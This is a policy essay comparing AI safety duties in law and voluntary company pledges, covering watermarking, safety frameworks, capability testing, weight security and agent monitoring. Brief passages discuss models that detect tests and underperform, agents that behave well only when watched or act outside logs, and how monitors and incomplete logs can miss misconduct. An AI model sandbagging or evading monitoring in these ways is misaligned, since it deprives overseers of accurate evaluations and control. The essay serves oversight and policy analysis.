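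These percentages are averages of expert opinion. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they used a much stricter threshold for catastrophe of 800 million deaths. The experts may also have had different kinds of harm in mind, since a financial loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than a million deaths. Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the probabilities entirely. Some people who make the opposing argument took part in the study, including Noam Kolt as a panellist and Stephen Casper as one of its many co-authors, but two people among 272 could not have moved the averages far.

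Saeri and colleagues define the risk of false information as AI systems spreading falsehoods inadvertently, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose of a drug. A label identifying the answer as machine-generated might make the patient more careful, but it would not correct the dose. Labels are meant to stop people from being deceived, and labels on synthetic images could help most with deliberate deception, which is a separate risk called "disinformation and influence".

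The experts did worry about deliberate deception. When Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to name the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1 per cent included disinformation and influence, placing it third behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and power centralization (23.5 per cent). If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 per cent, so even the top concern was named only about twice as often as chance would predict. Because expert opinion was so widely spread, a legislator who spent time on disinformation would not be ignoring it.

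The panel was clearer about who should act, giving most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the public were the most vulnerable, but the panel assigned them at most moderate responsibility. Labels fit this division poorly because the developer adds the label, but the user has to notice it, understand it and decide what to believe.

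### Coverage against severity

Both studies use the same list of risks, so they can be compared directly, though they are not fully independent because several researchers worked on both. None of the five risks that experts rated most severe is among the five that the most documents cover, and one of them, power centralization, is among the five that the fewest cover.

This looks like neglect, but it is also roughly what chance would produce. If someone drew two lists of five at random from 24 risks, they would have nothing in common about a quarter of the time:

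(19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.27

The five most severe risks and the five least covered have one risk in common, which is about what two random lists of five from the 24 risks would share on average (5 × 5/24 ≈ 1.04). The lists therefore do not show that legislators avoid the most serious risks. They are more consistent with coverage having little to do with severity as experts judge it, though comparing the rankings of all 24 risks would be a stronger test.

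The risks closest to the streetlight argument are neither among the five most covered nor among the five least covered. These are dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which experts considered the most likely of the top five to cause a catastrophe. Multi-agent risk is among the least covered, but experts put it neither among the five most severe risks nor among their five leading concerns. Power centralization is on both lists, so it is a stronger example of neglect. Environmental harm is also a better example than it first seems, because it was among the five risks that experts thought would stay above a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe even after practical precautions.

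Coverage matches expert opinion somewhat better by sector. The documents in the pilot covered public administration, scientific research and national security most, and accommodation and food, the arts, and real estate least. Experts also considered national security highly vulnerable, and hotels, restaurants and the arts less vulnerable. But they were just as worried about information and finance, which were not among the three most covered sectors.

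Some of the apparent gaps may also come from how CSET built the AGORA archive, which includes a document only if it deals directly and substantively with AI. This rule excludes an ordinary antitrust law that a competition authority could use to stop one company from controlling the market for AI models, and a general environmental law that a state could use to limit a data centre's emissions. Older laws like these may address part of the risk of power centralization and environmental harm. No comparable body of older law covers multi-agent risk, so its low coverage in AGORA is more likely to reflect a real gap.

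## Which voluntary promises companies kept

AI companies made safety promises to governments before most of these laws took effect. No court could enforce those promises, so the companies' record of keeping them gives some idea of which duties they find easy. The record is also directly relevant to SB 53, which made some of these promises compulsory.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked at what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator it had published enough evidence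 of meeting. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about three-quarters of the points, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The table gives the average score for each commitment and the number of companies that met its most and least popular parts.

| Commitment | Average | Most companies | Fewest companies |
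|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | Mark images and video (15) | Mark audio (14) |
| Public reporting | 64% | Describe what the model can do (16) | Publish safety evaluations (5) |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Advance safety research (12) | Empower trust and safety teams (2) |
| Information sharing | 53% | Join a forum (16) | Share information with government (2) |
| Red-teaming (adversarial testing) | 35% | Use outside testers (8) | Cover all the listed risks (2) |
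| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | Support such research (9) | Help citizens understand AI (0) |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 34% | Add AI to an existing reward scheme (7) | Set up a new reward scheme (4) |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Store the weights securely (4) | Detect insider threats (1) |

Visible labels rank highest and protection of model weights against theft ranks lowest, which is roughly the order a streetlight effect would produce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The red-teaming scores show a similar pattern. Amazon documented tests for safety, security, privacy and fairness, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what happened when they used tools. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list.

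### Points for not making pictures

The average watermark score needs correcting because eight of the 16 companies made no audio or images and received full marks by default. The other eight averaged 83.9 per cent according to the paper, or 84.4 per cent when calculated from the company scores. Six of them received full marks, Stability AI received 75 per cent and Apple received zero.

The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, because Palantir can be scored in two ways. As far as the researchers know, Palantir, a data-analysis company, does not develop frontier models, so it gets full marks by default in the higher average and zero in the lower one. Without Palantir, the average is about 18 per cent.

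Even 18 per cent may be unfair to some of the others. Wang and colleagues concede that the commitment made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. Comparing only the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, avoids much of this problem. They averaged 44 per cent on weight security, and the five that make images or audio all had full marks for watermarks. So the gap is smaller among the companies that matter most for catastrophic risk, but still large.

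### What the researchers could see

The study is itself subject to the streetlight effect, because it counts only what companies made public. Just one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. Companies want people to know that they watermark images, and their membership of standards groups is a matter of record, but they have good reason to keep quiet about how they watch their own staff for signs of theft. The 17 per cent figure therefore measures how much evidence of their security companies published, and some may have guarded their weights well without disclosing it.

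Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company published evidence for every security indicator. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) later found that eight of 13 developers disclosed how they prevented the theft or unauthorised release of their weights. The two studies cover different companies and use different tests, so their counts, a few companies and then eight, are only roughly comparable. Still, some of the eight disclosed this because the researchers' questionnaire asked them to, so secrecy cannot have been the whole reason for the earlier silence.

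The scoring may also give too much credit for watermarks. The White House had asked for "robust" mechanisms, but Amazon earned its point for images partly by stating that its Nova models watermark every image and video. The researchers did not test whether the marks survived cropping or compression. Nemecek and colleagues criticize watermarking laws because a weak mark can pass for compliance, and the same criticism applies to this scorecard.

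### Cheap promises that companies broke

Technical difficulty explains some of the other scores poorly. A company that already pays outsiders to find security flaws can extend the scheme to its AI systems by changing the rules. Salesforce had such a scheme but did not say whether it covered AI. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting, and secrecy does not excuse them, because researchers will not report flaws to a scheme they have never heard of.

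None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although it sounds like the easiest promise on the list. That result partly reflects strict marking. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for public education about AI, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limitations or effects.

The most useful comparisons are between two parts of the same commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Safety tests take more work than a product announcement, and the commercial incentives also differ, because a good description attracts customers while a worrying test result may put them off. Every company also met the commitment to join a forum by joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public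 information with the government, by agreeing to let the institute test their models before and after release. Companies may have disliked giving a government body access to something valuable more than any technical work involved.

### Disclosures that companies withdrew

Voluntary disclosure can decline from one year to the next. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has 100 yes-or-no indicators, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to just under 41 in 2025.

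The fall in scores overstates the actual decline. Wan and colleagues used a revised test in which 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the old ones were stricter. They also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which each scored 14. Much of the earlier rise had come from companies filling in reports for the index, and the number that did so fell from 14 to seven. The researchers compiled reports for six other companies, which scored on average about half as much as those that filled in their own.

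But seven of the nine companies that the index scored in both years went down. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, the French developer, from 55 to 18, while IBM climbed from 64 to 95. (IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, so it probably had fewer valuable secrets to protect than the frontier developers did.)

The best evidence of a real decline is information that companies used to publish but no longer do. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, withdrew the size of its training data and its estimates of the energy used for training. These disclosures take almost no effort to keep up, and Wan and colleagues describe the computing supplier as especially easy for most companies to disclose. Companies can drop even very easy disclosures when they see no advantage in them, which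 supports Anthropic's case for making voluntary disclosures compulsory.

In the newer index, too, developers reported more on capabilities than on risks. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do, while four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that capability scores help sell a model, while risk scores could help someone sue its maker.

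### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise. They would publish a framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Twenty companies eventually signed. Eight of them had still not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included Mistral as well as all three Chinese signatories.

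*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard is deliberately high for a young industry. The scores also cover only what the documents contain, so a careful company with a short document would do badly.

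In some of the results, companies scored higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, which researchers do not yet know how to make reliable. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover kinds of risk not listed in advance.

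Companies also scored poorly on promises that don't depend on unsolved science. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, a promise they could make in one sentence. The median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero, although banks and airlines have had such executives for years.

Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion. The table compares that score with the median.

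| Part of the framework | Best of all companies combined | Median | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Reducing risks | 54% | 21% | 33 points |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 points |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% | 22 points |

Companies fall furthest short of the best available practice in governance, even though competitors have already written most of what they need. This suggests that difficulty is not the main obstacle. Governance is also the part of a framework that gives somebody the authority to overrule management, which makes it unwelcome even where it would be easy to adopt. Several of the duties cut from SB 53 were likewise easy but unwelcome.

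Many companies that made commitments worded them so that they could avoid acting, saying they "may consider" a measure or would take it "as appropriate". xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without the document of test results it had promised in its framework.

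Vague promises are easy to escape and hard to audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating each promise into specific controls that a reviewer can check, and predicts that companies would follow these more reliably because they are clearer. On that view, some promises look hard to keep only because they are vaguely worded.

### Promises to stop

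By the summer of 2026 the main developers had published longer frameworks, partly because American and European deadlines were approaching. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. The index still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could make the final decision.

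All nine companies received a better grade for sharing information than for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. Information-sharing grades ranged from B+ to D-. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest existential-safety grade, a D+, and six companies failed. This resembles the gap in the White House study, though the two grades measure different things. Companies earn information-sharing credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for answering the institute's own questionnaire. A good existential-safety grade would require a convincing solution to the problem of controlling such AI, which nobody has solved.

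Companies' disclosure to the Future of Life Institute improved. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's questionnaire for the first time, and five also returned it for the 2026 edition. Over the same period, companies weakened some of their most consequential promises. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached their danger thresholds. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments had put a lasting replacement in place.

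Holding back a model takes no technical skill, but a company that does so may lose customers to a competitor. Some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a joint pause, if well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. That position is reasonable if a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, but it is a much weaker promise than the one they signed in Seoul, where the sentence about not deploying a dangerous model "at all" does not mention competitors.

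## How hard each duty is to meet and to check

So far, labels and published documents have served as examples of easy duties in AI law, and testing, security and control of agents as examples of hard ones.Putting a caption under a picture or a document on a website is easy, but making a mark that survives editing is harder, and so is checking whether a company's engineers did what its document promised.

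### Metadata and watermarks

A company can build a mark into the content or attach it to the file as metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture or text. The leading standard for this, C2PA, adds a cryptographic signature so software can detect whether anyone has altered the metadata. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company's Claude models attach signed metadata of this kind to image files, and any C2PA-aware program can read it.

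A signature makes the note hard to forge, but anyone can still delete it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, point out that social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy. A picture can therefore lose its note even when nobody meant to hide its origin.

A watermark changes the content itself. In an image, it makes small adjustments to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can. A one-megapixel colour picture contains three million numbers, so a watermark can spread its signal across many of them and survive the loss of some. Text offers far fewer places to hide a signal, because readers notice a changed word.

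Text watermarks get around this by using choices that don't matter to the reader. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" may be equally good, and normally a random number determines which one the model writes. With Anthropic's watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Anyone with the key can then check whether the choices in a passage match it more often than they would by chance. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

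Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key gives each candidate word a value of 0 or 1, and the watermark makes the model pick words worth 1 slightly more often. Ordinary text then averages about 0.5, while watermarked text might average 0.55. Nearly one in five ordinary passages of 100 words would score 0.55 or more by chance, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary passages of 1,000 words.

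Some long texts also carry little of the watermark. Only one word can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the key can't affect the choice. Computer code often has to be exact too. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections.

### Which marks survive editing

Nemecek and colleagues tested four watermarking systems from Google and Meta against everyday edits. They made five samples of each kind of content and altered each sample in two ways.

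| Content | Edits | Originals detected | Edited versions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Paraphrase; summary | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio | Changed speed; added noise | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images | Compression; added noise | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video | Changed speed; added noise | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The margin for text was narrow even before editing. The detection threshold was 0.52, and the five originals scored between 0.505 and 0.527. But five samples are very few, and Nemecek and colleagues had to use a small open Google model because they could not get detection scores from Gemini, the company's main product. The edits also differ in severity, since a summary replaces most of the words and compression barely changes how a picture looks. Anthropic expects its own mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

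Making a text mark durable enough to survive heavy editing also lets it survive malicious editing, as Puccetti (2026) explains in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. Someone could insert a slander into a harmless marked paragraph, and the AI company's model would appear to have written it. Signed metadata prevents this forgery but is easy to remove. Using both the mark and the metadata does not fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the metadata before editing the text.

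Puccetti finds that marking text takes little computing power compared with generating it, and Anthropic reports that marking has a negligible effect on speed and uses no extra tokens. The larger burdens are running a detector, keeping the key secret and agreeing with competitors on a way to check each other's marks. Puccetti concludes that no method can work across companies without such an agreement.

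### What the EU code of practice asks for

The AI Act's requirements for machine-readable marks apply only "as far as this is technically feasible". The code of practice published in June 2026 turns them into more specific steps. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main ones for companies that provide generative AI:

- Use at least two layers of machine-readable marks where no single technique is good enough, with metadata that is signed and time-stamped.
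- Watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. One layer is enough here, because plain text cannot carry metadata.
- Offer a detector, normally free of charge. Services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists and independent researchers always get free access.
- Make watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signal in the content that tells software which detector to use.

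Companies don't have to sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but it says that signing offers a simpler way to show compliance and that enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, according to Anthropic.

The code does not set a minimum standard for robustness. Nemecek and colleagues note that companies will test their marks by their own methods until common benchmarks exist. They propose that regulators require a minimum detection rate at a fixed rate of false alarms. Their scorecard gives its top score to a system that detects at least 95 per cent of AI content while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human content, and at least 90 per cent while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent. A university that checked 10,000 essays written by students without AI would wrongly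 flag 100 of them as AI-written at the 1 per cent rate and ten at the 0.1 per cent rate.

A regulator can test a company's mark more easily than a teacher can tell whether a model wrote an essay. The regulator can ask the company's model for a thousand passages, edit half of them in agreed ways, and run them all through the detector. Because the regulator knows where every passage came from, the results directly measure how well the mark works. A teacher who gets a negative result can't tell whether a student wrote the essay, another company's model wrote it, or somebody rewrote the model's text.

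Access to text detectors is still limited. Anthropic offers its detector to selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output, and plans to widen access. OpenAI is starting with researchers. But for images, OpenAI has previewed a public tool that checks for both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also applied the rule differently. Anthropic is watermarking text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI will mark text from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in the EU, and let business customers who build on its models choose whether to mark theirs. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

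OpenAI had earlier developed a text watermark but did not release it, reportedly in part because it expected users to object. A legal duty therefore brought text marking into use when having a working method had not. This suggests that at least some marking rules make companies do things they would not otherwise have done.

### How many systems carry marks and labels

Most leading developers scored well on their watermarking promise to the White House, but the wider market was far behind. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the European rules took effect. They found that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 8 per cent had adequate deepfake labels.

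If technical difficulty decided which marks providers used, visible labels would be more common than hidden ones, because a program can print "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture far more easily than it can hide a durable signal in the pixels. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the gap, which is that providers want to let customers create images with no sign that a machine made them, and a visible label is the sign customers are most likely to dislike. Part of the gap also comes from the researchers' strict reading of the law. They counted a label only if it was in the image itself, so that it would remain when somebody shared the picture, and did not accept a notice on the generator's website.

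These figures describe the market in early 2025, before the law was in force, so they do not measure compliance with it. The researchers published their detection software, so a regulator could repeat much of the exercise cheaply.

There is much less evidence about labels on platforms. YouTube Music announced in October 2026 that it was starting to label songs made mainly with AI. Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) described a check of nine uploads by three acts that the music press had reported as AI-made. None of the nine had a label on YouTube's public pages. The check included no song known to have a label, so it could not show that its method would have found one. YouTube had also said only that it was rolling the labels out, so they may not have reached these uploads yet.

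Meta has tried to give creators a reason to label their work. On 2 December 2026 it announced that Instagram and Facebook would limit the reach of unlabelled realistic AI-made images, video and audio, and would stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post them. Creators can restore a post's reach by adding the label or asking for a review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questions whether Meta will enforce the policy effectively. Meta can penalise only the content it detects, so the policy still depends on the marks or some other way of recognising AI.

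### Whether labels change what people believe

If most AI content is unlabelled, a viewer learns very little from a missing label. Suppose half of 1,000 realistic pictures are AI-made and 8 per cent of those have a label. Of the 960 pictures without one, 460 are AI-made, or about 48 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of all the pictures. If 90 per cent of the AI-made pictures had labels, only 50 of the 550 unlabelled ones would be AI-made, or about 9 per cent, and a missing label would be good evidence that the picture was real.

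People may nevertheless draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which flagging only some misleading content made people more likely to believe the rest. Those flags warned that content was misleading, so a neutral label about how a picture was made might have a weaker effect. The finding is as much a reason to want more complete labelling as it is to distrust labels.

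The designers of the EU's voluntary icon tested it on people in several member states. According to Freshfields, people noticed and understood the versions with a word such as "modified" significantly better than those without one. This finding is useful for design, but someone can notice and understand a label and still believe a false video.

People may also stop noticing labels. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite the EU's cookie notices as a disclosure so frequent that people often ignore it. Puccetti suggests using something like cookie banners to tell readers about AI text, though he concedes this would be a real burden on them. A website could fully comply with such a rule without making its readers any better informed.

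### Publishing a safety framework

An agency can quickly and easily check that a company has published the required information. Guha and colleagues explain why legislators like disclosure duties of this kind. The company collects the information, so the agency needs little expertise, and the law can require whatever is "relevant" or "material". Disclosure also requires less agreement. Banning police use of facial recognition requires most legislators to accept that its harms outweigh its benefits, while making the police disclose it only requires them to accept that the public should know.

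A duty is hard to meet when it requires information the company doesn't have. Under American government guidelines, developers should outline a project's potential impacts, but they may be unable to predict these before anyone uses the system. A law might also require an explanation of how a model reached its answer, although researchers don't agree on how to measure the quality of such explanations. Explaining every output could also be prohibitively expensive for a system that makes millions of predictions a day.

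Guha and colleagues argue that disclosure works best when people can understand the information, act on it and verify it. Nutrition labels, which Casper and colleagues use as their example of a process rule, are hard to verify. An official can see that a tin has a label but has to send the contents to a laboratory to check that the label is accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration gave up random sampling of foods, and government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

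Even listing the AI systems an organization uses can be hard. In 2020 a presidential order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system because it did not classify the system as AI. An earlier inventory took about 30 Stanford students more than a year. The agencies had no competitors or shareholders, so their omissions probably had more to do with unclear definitions and scarce staff than with a motive to hide anything.

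*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version for policymakers, also reports that fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs took government jobs. An agency without people who have this training may not know what to ask for, let alone whether the answers it gets are true.

Still, the essay allows that disclosure can be useful. It cites research finding that hedge funds changed their internal governance after financial disclosure became compulsory, which made their reports more accurate. It also recommends incident reporting as a relatively cheap way for governments to learn about AI risks. Two of its co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later helped write the expert report behind SB 53.

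### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53's duty to follow a published framework began within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026.

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with that rating, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing the model without those safeguards.

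OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said required the safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

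The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the new one lacked this ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. OpenAI had instead explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047 and was now at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

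The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. OpenAI said it was complying with the law, and nobody had established otherwise by then.

Publication made the complaint possible. An outside group compared two public documents and raised the issue within days, without access to the company's computers. But to decide whether OpenAI broke the law, the state would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote and judge a model's ability that OpenAI cannot measure directly. Clearer wording would easily fix the first problem, but even a clear promise about autonomous models depends on a way to recognise one.

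Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. OpenAI could have revised its framework before the release.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

To test a model for a dangerous capability, a developer first has to decide what would count as evidence of it. For hacking, this might be breaking into practice networks. The developer then gives the model suitable tools, runs each task many times and compares the results with a threshold. This requires computing power and specialists in fields such as biology and network security. Leading developers already do some of this testing, so they can afford it.

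An inspector could ask for the tasks, the number of attempts and the full records of what the model did, and could repeat some of the tests. These checks would expose invented results or a test that was far too easy, but they would not show that the model lacks the capability. A model that fails a hacking task 300 times in a row could still have a true success rate of 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 300 attempts about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who made 500 attempts with such a model would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Better tools or instructions might raise the success rate further, and a model that detects a test may perform below its ability.

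A test result also applies only to the model that was tested. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey of missing tools, lists as unsolved the problem of proving that the model the public uses is the one auditors examined. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, could solve part of this. The developer would record the hash of the model it tested, and an inspector would later compute the hash of the model on the developer's servers. If anyone had changed a single number in the model, the hashes would almost certainly differ.

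Nemecek and colleagues propose using hashes to certify a watermark's settings. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a newer technique that would let a company prove that its system meets a requirement without revealing how the system works. Neither technique shows whether the original test was good. A model's hash would also stay the same if the tools and instructions around the model changed, even though such changes can affect what it does.

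### Computing power as a substitute for tests

The computing power that laws use to identify frontier models is much easier to check than a dangerous capability. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ / (25,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

An inspector could compare the developer's figure with the number of chips it owned or rented and how long it used them, without having to understand the model.

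Computing power is less reliable as a measure of danger. Guha and colleagues warn that developers could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs. They also cite an experiment in which a drug-discovery model, running on the researchers' own server, took less than six hours to design 40,000 molecules that met their threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. The experiment supports Newsom's point about small, specialised models. The model was not a large language model, so a rule aimed at the biggest general-purpose models would have missed it.

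Large models may still be unsafe to ignore, despite the drug-discovery example, because a general-purpose model might help with many kinds of attack, including ones nobody thought to test for. A model's size is some indication of how many kinds it could help with.

### Securing model weights

A model's weights are a file, so protecting them means controlling every copy and everyone who can reach one. A developer has to limit which employees can copy the weights, watch for unusual transfers and protect the servers that run the model for customers. The main burden may be that each restriction slows down researchers, who use the weights every day.

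Some of these measures are easy to check. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about four and a half hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the servers holding the model to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days, giving the company far more time to notice. An inspector could confirm the limit by trying to send a large file.

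The US government already certifies a narrower kind of security in a similar way. Nemecek and colleagues describe how accredited private laboratories test cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, against a published standard. A government institute validates the results and keeps a public register, and federal agencies buy only validated products. Officials can therefore verify demanding security requirements if someone has written a precise standard and trained independent testers.

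A whole company is harder to certify than one component. A traffic limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and an attacker needs only one route that the inspectors overlooked. Inspectors can hire professional hackers to attempt a theft, but a failed attempt shows only that those hackers could not succeed with the time and money they had, and a foreign intelligence service might have much more of both. A successful thief also leaves the original file in place, so the absence of a reported theft is weak evidence of good security.

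Disclosure is a poor substitute for inspection of security, because a public statement detailed enough to verify could also help a thief. In a confidential inspection, a regulator could check a precise standard more reliably than the descriptions of security in SB 53 or the "adequate" security in Article 55, but someone would first have to write that standard.

### Monitoring agents

The developer of an agent has to watch the agent's actions as well as its words. This usually requires a log of every action, limits on what the agent can access, software that flags suspicious behaviour and people who can stop the agent in time. Logs are easy to keep, but reviewing the flagged behaviour takes a lot of staff time, because harmful actions are rare and even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms.

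Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day, staff will receive nine genuine warnings and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes per warning, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in eight-hour shifts. If the agents take ten times as many actions, the company will need more than 100 reviewers or a monitor with fewer false alarms, or it will have to leave some warnings unread.

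A regulator could inspect the log, count the unread warnings and measure how quickly staff respond. It could also have an agent try something forbidden but harmless, such as opening a decoy file of passwords, and see whether anyone notices. This would test the whole chain from the log to the human response, which a written policy cannot do. The regulator would not need an explanation of why the agent acted as it did, which Guha and colleagues would expect to be costly or impossible to provide for each action.

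The check fails if the log is incomplete. An agent may act through a customer's computer, where its developer sees only part of what happens, or it may start another program that leaves no record with the developer. A planted test also covers only the kinds of misconduct the inspector thought of. If an agent can recognise the test, a good result may show only how it behaves when somebody is watching.

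Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 specifies how many warnings a person may handle or how quickly somebody must respond.

### The five duties compared

The scores below are rough judgements. Those for ease of enactment reflect what California and the EU have passed. Those for ease of compliance apply to leading developers, since a small firm would find most of these duties harder.

| Duty | Easy to enact? | Easy to comply with? | Easy to verify? |
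|---|---|---|---|
| Mark AI content | Easy: California and the EU both require it | Easy for visible labels and metadata; medium for image watermarks; hard for text marks that survive rewriting | Easy for a visible label; medium for a watermark in fresh output; hard for text that people have rewritten |
| Publish a safety framework | Medium: California passed this after a stricter bill failed | Easy | Easy for publication; hard for whether the developer followed it |
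| Test for dangerous capabilities | Medium: the EU requires tests; California settled for published summaries | Medium: developers can run tests, but lack a direct measure of some abilities | Medium for whether the tests took place; hard for whether the model is safe |
| Secure model weights | Medium: the EU requires adequate security; California requires a description | Hard against a well-funded attacker | Medium for individual safeguards; hard for the company as a whole |
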